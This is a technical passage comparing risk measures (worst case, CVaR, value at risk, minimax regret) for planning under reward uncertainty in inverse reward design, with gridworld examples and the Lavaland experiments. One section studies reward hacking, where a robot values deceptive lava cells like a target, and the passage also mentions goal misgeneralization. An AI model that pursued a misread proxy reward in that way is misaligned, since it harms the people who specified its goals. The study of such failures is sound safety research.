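Both versions of the worst case depend on where the engineer puts the zero of a feature, which makes no difference to expected reward. In an example with one feature and sampled weights of +1 and −1, the actions left and right have feature values of 3 and 2.

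| Action | Feature value | Returns | Worst | Value less 3 | Returns | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 3, −3 | −3 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 2, −2 | −2 | −1 | −1, 1 | −1 |

The worst-case planner chooses right with the original values. Subtracting 3 from both values makes it choose left, although the actions themselves haven't changed. An expected-reward planner is indifferent in either case because the mean weight is zero. More generally, a shift adds the same amount to every option's average return, so it doesn't affect how an expected-reward planner ranks them.

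Under the general rule, the choice of plan can depend on where the features' zero point is set. If we subtract one option's features from every option's features, that option scores 0 under every sampled reward, and it wins unless another option scores higher under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this clearly undesirable because the zero point is arbitrary. Shifting the features doesn't affect the inference, so the problem arises only when the planner takes the worst case.

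Their answer is that a reward means something only in comparison with another reward. Before taking the worst case, the agent subtracts from each sampled reward its value at a reference point:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{i}\left(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi) - c_i\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is the value that the sampled weights $w_i$ assign to the reference. Shifting the features changes the return and $c_i$ equally, so the plan stays the same. The engineer must still choose the reference, and that choice determines what the agent does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study three references.

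One option is to use the initial state as the reference point by setting its features to zero. Staying put then scores 0 under every sampled reward, so the agent tends to remain there when the samples disagree widely. Like the "do nothing" baselines for penalty terms, this is a poor default for a car on a highway. It also assumes that the robot starts somewhere acceptable. Suppose Rob starts on a lava cell. Relative to staying there, each step on dirt is worth −3, −1, 0 or +4 under the four lava weights. The worst is −3, so Rob stays on the lava unless the reward for reaching the target outweighs the apparent penalty for the walk.

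Another option is to use the training behaviour as the reference, setting $c_i = w_i^{\top}\tilde\phi$. The agent then falls back on matching the feature counts that the proxy produced in the training environment, which only makes sense if the test environment allows similar counts. The maps used by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did allow this, and this reference worked best in their preliminary comparison, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

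They also try the logarithm of the normalising constant of the maximum entropy distribution over trajectories:

$$c_i = \log\int_{\xi}\exp\left(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi.$$

Subtracting the log normalizing constant for $w_i$ turns a route's return into the log-probability that a roughly optimal agent with reward $w_i$ would take that route. *Inverse Reward Design* loosely describes this as controlling for the total amount of reward on offer. The agent then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sampled reward, with no fixed fallback behaviour.

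The three differ in this invented example. Rob has sampled two rewards, A and B, and can stay where it is, repeat its training behaviour, or take a new route.

| Option | Return under A | Return under B | Worst, relative to staying | Worst, relative to training behaviour | Worst, relative to log constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4.3 |
| Training behaviour | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4.3 |
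| New route | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.3 |

The planner makes a different choice with each reference, although the posterior and the planning rule stay the same. With the log constant, it chooses the new route because that route is close to the best option under both rewards, though not the best under either.

This method can send Rob into the lava. In the example with lava weights of −50, 0 and +50, the straight route returned −94, 6 and 106, and the detour returned 2 each time. If these are the only two routes, the log constants are about 2, 6 and 106. Subtracting these gives the straight route a worst score of −96, under the lava weight of −50, and the detour a worst score of −104, under the weight of +50. Rob therefore drives straight through, because the agent now treats missing a large gain as badly as it treats a large loss. The method is close to minimising the largest regret.

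Later work on learning from demonstrations uses the demonstrator as the reference. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) scores a policy by either its own expected return or how much that return exceeds the demonstrator's under the same sampled reward. The planner then optimises the CVaR of this score, which is less conservative than optimising the strict minimum.

Suppose a demonstrator walked over eight dirt cells and one patch of gravel. Dirt has weight −1, and the sampled gravel weights are +2 and −5. Rob can cross six dirt cells and the gravel, or seven dirt cells and no gravel. If he maximizes his worst-case return, he avoids the gravel, because that route could return −11 and the other returns −7. If he maximizes his worst-case return relative to the demonstrator's, he takes the gravel route. It has two fewer dirt cells than hers, so it is better by 2 whatever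 gravel is worth, while the other route could be worse than hers by 1. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern in general terms. The agent imitates the demonstrator where it is uncertain about a feature's value and improves on the demonstrator where it is confident. The weakness is that Rob walks on gravel only because she did, and she may have been careless.

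Moving a reward's zero point is one of many ways to change the reward without changing the best behaviour. Another is potential-based reward shaping, in which an engineer assigns any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor per step. The intermediate terms cancel along a route, and the optimal policy stays the same.

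*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines training in which an adversary keeps choosing the worst reward within a fixed budget, and prevents the adversary from using that budget on reward differences that cannot affect behaviour. This produced a higher worst-case return than the usual max-min training with the same budget, both on MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworld tasks, and in the other tasks tested. The paper proposes that this is because every change the adversary makes can now affect behaviour. The adversary does not draw from a posterior over what a designer meant, so the result applies to inverse reward design only by analogy. It does suggest that getting the zero point right removes only one of the irrelevant differences that can distort a worst case.

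### How many rewards to sample

The planner takes the minimum over a finite sample, so it can miss a bad reward that the posterior contains. Each draw from Rob's posterior has a one-in-four chance of giving lava a weight of −5. If no draw does, the worst lava weight Rob can have drawn is −1, so the straight route looks no worse than −4 and Rob crosses the lava. The probability of this is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, for ten draws and about 42% for three.

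Sampling also affects the two versions of the minimum differently. Suppose a map has five unfamiliar terrains, and each independently has a one-in-four chance of a weight of −5. With ten draws, a per-step planner has at least one −5 for every terrain about 75% of the time. A trajectory-wide planner allows for all five being bad only if a single draw gives all five a weight of −5, which happens in about 1% of sets of ten draws. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is why the per-step version was more robust in their preliminary tests.

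With four possible weights, drawing more samples solves the problem, because the minimum can never fall below −5. Under an unbounded distribution, the minimum keeps falling as the sample grows. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives its unknown tile a normal prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. The lowest of ten draws from this prior averages about −16, the lowest of a hundred about −26 and the lowest of a thousand about −33. If Rob could save 25 dirt cells by crossing one such tile, it would usually cross with ten draws and go round with a thousand. Unlike an estimate of the mean, this minimum does not converge, so the number of samples affects how cautious the plan is as well as how much computing it takes. A measure such as CVaR, which averages over a fixed share of the worst cases, does not keep falling as samples are added.

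Worst-case planning can fail to distinguish between plans at all. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers every reward that fits an expert's demonstrations in one environment and asks which policy does best in another under the worst of them. In a small example, every policy has some consistent reward that makes the worst-case objective diverge, so all policies are equally good solutions. Restricting the rewards to a bounded set fixes this, but for Rob, someone then has to decide how bad lava could be.

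A planner doesn't need to sample rewards if the set of possible rewards is bounded. In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018), an agent plans for the worst case over all reward weights consistent with an expert's demonstrations. The expert demonstrates in a 10-by-10 gridworld containing only some of the five terrain types, and the agent must then reach a goal in a 50-by-50 gridworld containing all five. Because the agent considers the whole set, it can't miss a reward under which its plan does badly, as it could with sampling, but it also gives a barely plausible reward as much influence as a likely one.

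If the agent does sample, it helps to know how much of the posterior the sample covers. For a plan fixed in advance, 29 draws are enough to include one from its worst tenth of cases with 95% probability. A planner chooses its plan after looking at the sample, though, and tends to choose one that the sampled rewards happen to flatter. Results from scenario optimisation, which replaces an infinite set of constraints with a random sample of them, allow for this. According to a bound reviewed in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), it is enough for a convex problem to have

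$$N \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right)$$

samples, where $m$ is the number of quantities the planner can adjust. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chance that a fresh draw breaks the guarantee is then at most $\varepsilon$. In worst-case planning, a fresh draw breaks the guarantee if it gives the chosen plan a lower return than any sampled reward did.

If Rob can choose at random between the straight route and the detour, it adjusts two quantities, the probability of going straight and the return it can guarantee. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, 100 samples are then enough by the bound. For a planner that adjusts 400 quantities, such as one for each of four actions in every cell of a 10-by-10 grid, the figure is about 8,060. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound is only a sufficient condition. The bound also assumes that the samples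 come from the posterior, which the approximations to the normalising constant do not ensure, and it does not limit how low the return could be in the uncovered tenth of the posterior.

### The pot of gold

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their planner also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Suppose Rob's path crosses three dirt cells, worth −1 each, and one cell of an unfamiliar kind, which nine of his ten sampled rewards value at +100 and one at −5. Going straight returns 86.5 on average, while a detour over seven dirt cells returns −7. A worst-case planner takes the detour because going straight could return −8, so it gives up a likely return of 97 to avoid the risk of losing one more point.

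The training environment contained neither gold nor lava, so the posterior can distinguish them only if the prior does. Changing the reference point fixes one case but causes a failure in another. With the log normalising constant as the reference, Rob would go for the gold, since avoiding it would score very badly under the nine favourable rewards, but the same reference sent Rob through the lava when one of three samples valued lava at +50. Avoiding everything unfamiliar is defensible where a mistake could wreck the robot and a missed opportunity matters little, but it is much harder to defend where most things are new.

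Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to remedy this. Liampas builds a planner that asks such questions. The agent collects the environments it meets into batches and plans cautiously in the meantime. For each batch it asks small questions like those in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, and the designer answers each one separately for every environment. The agent updates its posterior one environment at a time and carries the result over to the next batch. If the designer shows that gold is good, gold's lowest sampled weight rises and Rob stops avoiding it. Until then Rob keeps avoiding gold, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

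The decision to ask questions has to come from outside the worst-case rule, because a question may have no value under that rule. If Rob could ask Alice which of the four lava weights is the true one before setting out, an expected-reward planner would go straight on hearing +2, 0 or −1 and take the detour on hearing −5. Its average return would be −3.75, compared with −4 if it did not ask, so the question would be worthwhile if asking lowered the return by less than 0.25. A worst-case planner can already guarantee −7 by taking the detour, and the worst answer Alice could give would still leave it with −7, so it gains nothing by asking. Liampas avoids this problem by fixing the number of rounds of questions in advance.

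*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) deals with the same reluctance in an agent that is pessimistic about how the world works. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and the designer explicitly sets the degree of caution through a single parameter that controls the size of the set. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent may hand control at any step to a mentor, either a person or a known safe policy. Cohen proves that the agent's performance comes to at least match the mentor's while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. The agent is idealised, and the paper offers no practical algorithm. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor never touches the gold, the agent may never touch it either.

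## Other measures of risk and the choices they lead to

The average and the worst case are both risk measures, which are rules that turn the distribution of a plan's possible returns into one number to maximise. Economists and engineers have proposed many others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cited several in 2017, but they chose the worst case as "a simple approach" and left the comparison to future work.

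Rob's lava example is small enough that we can apply the other risk measures by hand. Under the four equally likely lava weights, the straight route returns −1, −3, −4 or −8, averaging −4, and the detour always returns −7.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Value at risk at level $\alpha$ is the highest return that a plan reaches or beats with probability at least $\alpha$. With $X$ for the uncertain return,

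$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \geq x) \geq \alpha\}.$$

The straight route returns −4 or better under three of the four weights, so its value at risk at level 0.75 is −4. That is better than the detour's −7, so Rob crosses the lava. The value at risk would still be −4 if the worst lava weight were −5,000 instead of −5, because the measure leaves out the worst quarter of cases. At any level above 0.75, the straight route's value at risk drops to −8 and Rob takes the detour.

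Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give a more extreme case, in which lower costs are better. One plan costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A planner that uses value at risk and leaves out the worst 30% of cases picks the second plan, since 1.99 is less than 2. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* also objects that value at risk leaves out rare catastrophes. Lava is likely to be such a catastrophe, because a posterior may give only a small probability to the weight that makes it disastrous.

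Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the returns in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it averages −8 and −4 to get −6, and Rob crosses. At $\alpha = 0.75$, only the −8 remains, and he takes the detour. Between these levels, the −4 gets partial weight, and the two routes tie at $\alpha = 2/3$.

Papers define the level differently. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the convention used here, but *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses $\alpha$ for the share of bad cases, so its $\alpha = 0.25$ corresponds to a level of 0.75 here.

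A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the value at risk. This works for continuous distributions but can go wrong with a handful of sampled rewards. At 0.75 it would average −4 and −8 and score the straight route −6, so Rob would cross. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* therefore uses a form that works for any distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\sigma - X)_+\right]\right).$$

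The subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. At level 0.75 with $\sigma = -4$, only the return of −8 is below $\sigma$, by 4, so the formula gives $-4 - 4 \times (0.25 \times 4) = -8$. No other value of $\sigma$ gives a higher result.

Rigter and colleagues explain that CVaR can also be described as a game. An adversary may multiply the probability of any case by up to $1/(1-\alpha)$, as long as the probabilities still add up to one, and CVaR is the lowest average return the adversary can produce. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary can double probabilities, so it puts half the probability on −8 and half on −4. At $\alpha = 0.75$ it can quadruple them, so it puts all the probability on −8.

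This makes CVaR a natural choice for an agent that doubts its own posterior. Rob's posterior rests on guesses about the prior, the designer's rationality and the proxies Alice considered. If those guesses made −5 up to four times less likely than it should have been, the average return of Rob's plan would still be no lower than its CVaR at 0.75. But if the prior left out a weight of −50, its probability would be zero, and multiplying that by four would make no difference. The economist Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that decision theory in general has this limit, because it starts from a list of possible truths and does not deal with possibilities missing from it.

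### Penalising the spread

Another approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - k\,\mathrm{Var}[X].$$

The straight route's returns differ from their average by 3, 1, 0 and −4, so the variance is 6.5. Rob crosses when $k$ is below about 0.46 and takes the detour when it is above that.

The right value of $k$ depends on the units of the reward. If Alice multiplied all her weights by ten, the average returns would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so Rob would start to take the detour at a $k$ of about 0.046.

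Variance also counts better-than-expected returns as risk. Suppose a plan returns −6 under one sampled reward and +10 under another, equally likely, and the alternative returns −7 for certain. The uncertain plan is better under both rewards, but its average is 2 and its variance is 64, so at $k = 1$ it scores −62 and the planner picks the alternative. Majumdar and Pavone show the same problem with two controllers. The first receives a penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and the second receives 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first penalty is never larger, but adding the variance to the average gives 3.75 for the first controller and 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second.

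Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation fixes the problem with units, since the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards. But the planner can still prefer a plan that is worse in every case. The plan that returns −6 or +10 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 8, so a planner that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, like the one in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, would score it −14 and prefer the certain −7.

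Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use an exponential utility instead, which for a cautious agent amounts to

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-\kappa X)\right], \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

When $\kappa$ is small, the score is close to the average return minus $\kappa/2$ times the variance. At larger values, the lowest returns dominate the sum, and high returns hardly matter. At $\kappa = 1$, the plan that returns −6 or +10 scores −5.3 and beats −7, as it should. In the lava example, Rob crosses when $\kappa$ is below about 1.4.

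### Mixing the average with the worst cases

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* maximises a weighted combination of the average and CVaR:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X].$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the agent maximises the average, and at $\lambda = 0$ it maximises CVaR. For the straight route, with CVaR at level 0.75, the score is $-4\lambda - 8(1-\lambda)$, or $-8 + 4\lambda$. The score exceeds −7 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, and Rob then crosses. The designer now has to set both $\alpha$, which determines which cases count as bad, and $\lambda$, which determines how much the rest matter.

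The second test is the pot of gold, which a worst-case planner avoids. The direct route returns 97 under nine of ten sampled rewards and −8 under the tenth, while the detour again returns −7.

| Measure | Score of lava route | Rob's choice | Score of gold route | Rob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −4 | crosses | 86.5 | takes the gold |
| Worst case | −8 | detours | −8 | detours |
| Value at risk at 0.75 | −4 | crosses | 97 | takes the gold |
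| CVaR at 0.75 | −8 | detours | 55 | takes the gold |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | −7.25 | detours | −409.6 | detours |
| Exponential utility, κ = 1.5 | −7.1 | detours | −6.5 | takes the gold |
| 0.2 × average + 0.8 × CVaR at 0.75 | −7.2 | detours | 61.3 | takes the gold |

CVaR, the mix and exponential utility avoid the lava and still take the gold. At a stricter level of 0.9, CVaR alone avoids the gold, because the worst tenth of cases consists entirely of the one bad reward. Because the gold's possible gain is very large, the mix still takes it once $\lambda$, the weight on the average, exceeds about 0.011. The mix avoids the lava for $\lambda$ up to 0.25.

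This success relies on a posterior that already leans nine to one towards gold. All the measures in the table depend only on the distribution of returns. If Rob's prior treats all unfamiliar terrain alike, gold and lava have the same distribution of returns, so each measure gives them the same score.

### Coherence

Majumdar and Pavone ask what any sensible robot's risk measure should satisfy. They build on four requirements from finance, and a measure that meets all four is coherent. Restated for returns instead of costs, they are:

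- a plan that does at least as well as another in every case never scores lower;
- adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the score;
- multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by it;
- two jobs together never score lower than the sum of their separate scores, because a bad result in one may coincide with a good result in the other.

The average, the worst case, CVaR and any weighted mix of the average and CVaR are coherent. The variance penalty breaks the first requirement, as the plan that returned −6 or +10 showed, and the third, because it depends on units. It meets the second, since adding a fixed amount to every return leaves the variance unchanged and shifts the score by that amount, although Majumdar and Pavone list it as breaking that requirement too. Exponential utility breaks the third and fourth.

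Value at risk breaks only the fourth, which matters to a robot that judges a route piece by piece. Suppose Rob comes to two unfamiliar patches, and each independently has an 80% chance of returning −1 and a 20% chance of returning −5. At a level of 0.75, each patch scores −1, but the two together score −6 because the chance that both return −1 is only 64%. A robot that approved each patch separately would therefore add the scores to get −2 and underestimate the risk of the whole route by its own measure. With CVaR, each patch scores −4.2 and the pair scores −6.64, which is better than the sum of −8.4.

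Any coherent measure is also an average under the worst distribution in some fixed set, which generalises the adversary in the game for CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone also require that plans with the same probabilities of returns score the same, and that combining two risks brings no benefit when they always rise and fall together. The measures that meet all six requirements are exactly the weighted mixes of CVaR at different levels, including the plain average, which is CVaR at level 0. Majumdar and Pavone are less sure about the requirements on combining risks when a robot cannot carry out the parts of a task separately, for example when a humanoid controls its posture and gaze at once.

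In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulation, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

A planner that uses a coherent risk measure can still make different choices depending on where a feature's zero point is set. The second requirement covers adding the same amount to the return under every reward, but shifting a feature changes the return by a different amount under each. In the earlier example with weights of +1 and −1, the actions left and right had feature values of 3 and 2. CVaR at 0.5 is −3 for left and −2 for right, so the agent goes right. Subtracting 3 from both feature values changes CVaR to 0 for left and −1 for right, so the agent goes left. The CVaR planner therefore needs a reference point as much as the worst-case planner does.

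### Minimax regret

One possible reference is the best return available under each reward. The regret of a plan under a reward is the amount by which it falls short of the best plan for that reward, and a minimax regret planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\ \max_i\left(\max_{\xi'} w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi') - w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\right).$$

This is worst-case planning with $c_i$ set to the best return under the sampled weights $w_i$, so shifting the features cannot change the plan.

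| Lava weight | Best return | Regret of straight route | Regret of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| −5 | −7 | 1 | 0 |

The largest regret is 1 for the straight route and 6 for the detour, so Rob crosses. A worst-case planner takes the detour because crossing does 1 worse in the bottom row, and it ignores the rows where crossing does better by 3, 4 or 6. Manski remarks that people sometimes confuse the two rules, though they agree only in special cases.

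A minimax regret planner can still avoid disasters. If the worst lava weight were below −10 instead of −5, the regret from crossing would exceed 6, and Rob would take the detour. But the planner's caution depends as much on the most optimistic reward in the sample as on the most pessimistic. With the earlier lava weights of −50, 0 and +50, the largest regret is 96 for crossing and 104 for the detour, so Rob drives into the lava, as he did when the log normalising constant was the reference.

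Which rule is more reasonable depends on the consequences of a low return. Suppose that Rob has enough battery for a loss of 7 but would be stranded by a loss of 8. Avoiding the loss of 8 then matters more than any gain from a shortcut, so worst-case planning is the better rule. If each unit of loss is equally bad and Rob runs errands every day, refusing a likely saving of 3 to 6 to avoid a possible loss of 1 looks like a mistake.

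Randomising lowers the maximum regret further. If Rob crosses with probability $p$, his expected regret is $p$ when lava is worth −5 and $6(1-p)$ when it is worth +2. These are equal at $p = 6/7$, where both are about 0.86, and neither of the other weights gives a higher regret. Manski derives a general formula of this kind for a planner who must divide a population between two medical treatments with uncertain effects. Dividing the population spreads the risk over many patients. A company with seven robots could similarly send six across and one round, whereas worst-case planning would send all seven round. A single robot takes only one route, so randomising does not spread its risk in this way.

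Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue for using regret when a user has specified a reward only partly, for instance through upper and lower bounds. They consider worst-case planning too conservative, and they find regret more intuitive because it penalises a policy under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward. If a policy's largest regret is 1, its expected value is guaranteed to be within 1 of the best policy's, whichever reward in the set is the true one. Worst-case planning instead guarantees a minimum return. Rob's detour will return at least −7, but it may return 6 less than the best policy would have.

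Unlike worst-case planning, regret also gives Rob a reason to ask questions. If Alice told him what lava is worth, his largest regret would fall from 1 to 0, so a question is worth asking if it lowers his reward by less than 1. Regan and Boutilier found in experiments that choosing questions to reduce the largest regret led to good policies with fewer questions than worst-case planning needed.

They also mention that Leonard Savage, the statistician who first suggested the criterion, did not endorse it. Oddly, the criterion can make the choice between two routes depend on a third that Rob would never take. Suppose a new path opens that returns −12 under the first three rewards and −1 under the fourth. Its largest regret is 11, so Rob rejects it. But the best return under the fourth reward is now −1, which raises the straight route's regret there from 1 to 7. The detour's largest regret is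 still 6, so Rob now takes it. A worst-case planner compares −8 with −7 both before and after, so its preference between the two routes doesn't change. In a real gridworld with a huge number of routes, a designer could find it hard to see which unused route had changed the agent's choice.

Interest in minimax regret has grown since 2025. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies it to agents that stay capable in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. An adversary chooses the mix of training levels that maximizes the agent's expected regret, and the agent tries to minimize it. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines minimax regret over a set of Markov decision processes that may differ in their rewards, starting states and effects of actions. A set in which only the rewards differ would describe Rob's problem.

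### When chance plays a part

Rob's moves always succeed, so his only uncertainty is about the reward. If moves can fail, the designer has to decide which kind of uncertainty the risk measure should cover. Suppose a short path crosses two dirt cells beside a ditch, Rob has a one-in-ten chance of slipping in, and every sampled reward gives the ditch a penalty of 30. The path returns −2 or −32, with an average of −5, while the way round always returns −7. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* applies CVaR to the expected return under each sampled reward. That is −5 in every case, so Rob takes the short path at any risk level. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return, which varies with chance as well as with what the agent doesn't know. At a level of 0.75, the short path then scores −14, so Rob goes round. Rigter and colleagues give the example of a taxi whose direct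 route through the city centre is fastest on average but occasionally takes extremely long, because of some mix of unknown traffic conditions and red lights.

Chance can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent uses CVaR over the worst two-thirds of cases to choose between a certain return of −1 and a trip. The trip's first step leads, with equal probability, to a place where the return is 1 for certain or to a place where it is −10, 10 or 10 with equal probability. After the first step, the agent would value the first place at 1 and the second at 0, so it would prefer either one to the −1. Before setting out, however, it would choose the −1, because the worst two-thirds of the trip's cases have a return of −10 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of −1.75.

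Majumdar and Pavone avoid this by applying a measure one step at a time, so that the risk at each step includes the risk assessed at the next. They concede that the resulting number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of a total. Regret is difficult to break up this way because, as Regan and Boutilier point out, the adversary could then choose a different reward at every stage, which gives it too much power.

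### How cautious to be

The argument over worst-case planning is partly about which tasks it suits. Brown, Niekum and Petrik, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, contrast a car that sees an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner can clean the pattern with little risk. They criticise inverse reward design for planning as if a new patch of red flooring might be lava, and they consider it just as wrong to plan on the average reward where errors are dangerous, as in medicine or driving. Even for a car they would keep some weight on the average, since one that plans only for unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. Majumdar and Pavone also reject both extremes, because a car that must never crash would stay in the garage, and few passengers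 would be reassured by one that avoids crashing only on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would probably not disagree. They never argued that planning for the worst case is better than using CVaR or regret, and they wrote only that risk-averse planning "can work sometimes".

There is still a case for worst-case planning. Manski recommends it, along with minimax regret, to people who cannot credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. A designer who uses inverse reward design does have probabilities, but they come from a model of her own mistakes that may be badly wrong. CVaR allows for errors in these probabilities only up to a factor set by its level. The worst case over a given set of sampled rewards does not depend on their probabilities, but this means that one implausible sample can determine the plan. Brown, Niekum and Petrik also caution that their own method does not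 guarantee safety, because it protects only against the uncertainty the agent represents.

A designer who uses CVaR or the mix has to choose its settings. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from how people judge risk in the same kind of task. The number of sampled rewards also limits the choice. With ten equally likely samples, CVaR at 0.9 or any higher level is the lowest of the ten returns, so a designer who sets it to 0.99 gets worst-case planning. With 2,000 samples, CVaR at 0.99 averages the 20 lowest returns, so one outlying reward can no longer determine the plan by itself.

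## The Lavaland experiments

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the first experiments on worst-case planning over a reward posterior. They used Lavaland, a gridworld based on the story of Alice and Rob. A robot moves one cell at a time in four directions, over dirt, grass and lava, towards a target. Under the true reward, it should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The proxy reward comes from a training environment without lava, but the robot must then plan a route on a map with lava.

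### Maps, robots and the measure

The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The ratio of dirt to grass is the same in both, so lava is the only new thing in the terrain. A random generator produced the maps. It favoured layouts in which neighbouring cells match, so terrain lies in patches and a robot can usually find a way round the lava. It also penalised deviations from the intended proportions, which kept the amount of lava similar across test maps.

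The experiments compare three robots. The literal optimiser plans with the proxy reward as written. The other two infer a posterior over rewards from the proxy and plan for the worst case. One approximates the normalising constant by sampling proxies, and the other uses the constant from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The experiments measure the share of runs in which the robot enters at least one lava cell. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this measure by arguing that a conservative robot should plan to avoid a kind of cell it has never encountered.

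A robot indifferent to lava would enter it on only some runs. If each cell on a ten-cell route independently had a 5% chance of being lava, about 40% of routes would contain some. The actual share is lower because the lava lies in patches. A share much higher than 40% would suggest that something in the reward attracts the robot to lava.

The experiments have four conditions, which differ in what the robot can observe and how the researchers produced the proxy.

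| Condition | What the features record | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator each for grass, dirt, target and lava | Weights drawn at random |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors | Weights drawn at random |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements per cell | Linear fit to +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass |
| Classifier | A label for each cell: grass, dirt or target | +1, +0.1 and −0.2 placed on the labels |

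### Lava with its own indicator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions as proofs of concept. They concede that a designer who never thought of lava would be unlikely to have a feature for it.

Alice's proxy leaves out lava, which amounts to a weight of zero, but the proxy in the side-effects condition gives lava a random weight, like every other terrain. If the weights for lava and dirt are drawn independently from the same range, the literal robot prefers lava to dirt in about half the runs, and it may leave a dirt path to step on lava.

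Suppose the draw gives lava a weight of +0.7 and dirt +0.2. No training route touched lava, so the robot that uses inverse reward design disregards the +0.7 and plans with the lowest lava weight it has sampled, perhaps −0.9. In the experiment, robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava more reliably than the literal robot.

If Alice knew about lava and deliberately gave it a weight of −0.9, but her training environment had no lava, the robot would ignore this penalty too, because it would not affect the posterior. A worst-case planner would probably avoid lava anyway, so this would do little harm. But if she gave gold a bonus and her training environment had no gold, the robot would ignore the bonus and avoid the gold she had told it to collect.

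### Two sensors that stop agreeing

The reward-hacking condition has six features, three from each of two sensors, A and B. In training, both sensors identify grass, dirt and target correctly, so their readings always match. On the test maps, lava reads as grass on sensor A and as target on sensor B.

When the two sensors' readings match, the robot's behaviour depends only on the sum of their weights for each terrain. Suppose these sums are +10 for target and −3 for grass (invented numbers). Alice could have divided each sum between the sensors in many ways without noticing any difference in training. But the division affects the value of a lava cell, which is A's weight for grass plus B's weight for target.

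| Division of the weights | Grass cell | Target cell | Lava cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on sensor A | −3 | 10 | −3 |
| Half on each | −3 | 10 | 3.5 |
| All on sensor B | −3 | 10 | 10 |
| Target +20 on A and −10 on B, grass all on A | −3 | 10 | −13 |

If Alice's proxy puts all the weight on sensor B, a robot that takes the proxy literally values a lava cell as much as the real target and goes to whichever is closer. A worst-case planner that has sampled several ways of dividing the weight across the sensors goes to the real target, because its reward is 10 under all of them.

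How strongly the planner avoids lava depends on which divisions the prior allows. If the weights can only be split between the sensors, as in the top three rows, the worst value for lava is −3, and the robot would cross lava as readily as grass. It treats lava as worse than grass only if the posterior also contains divisions like the bottom row, where one sensor's weight has the opposite sign. In the experiment, the robots that used inverse reward design went to the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot did.

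### Terrain the robot cannot identify

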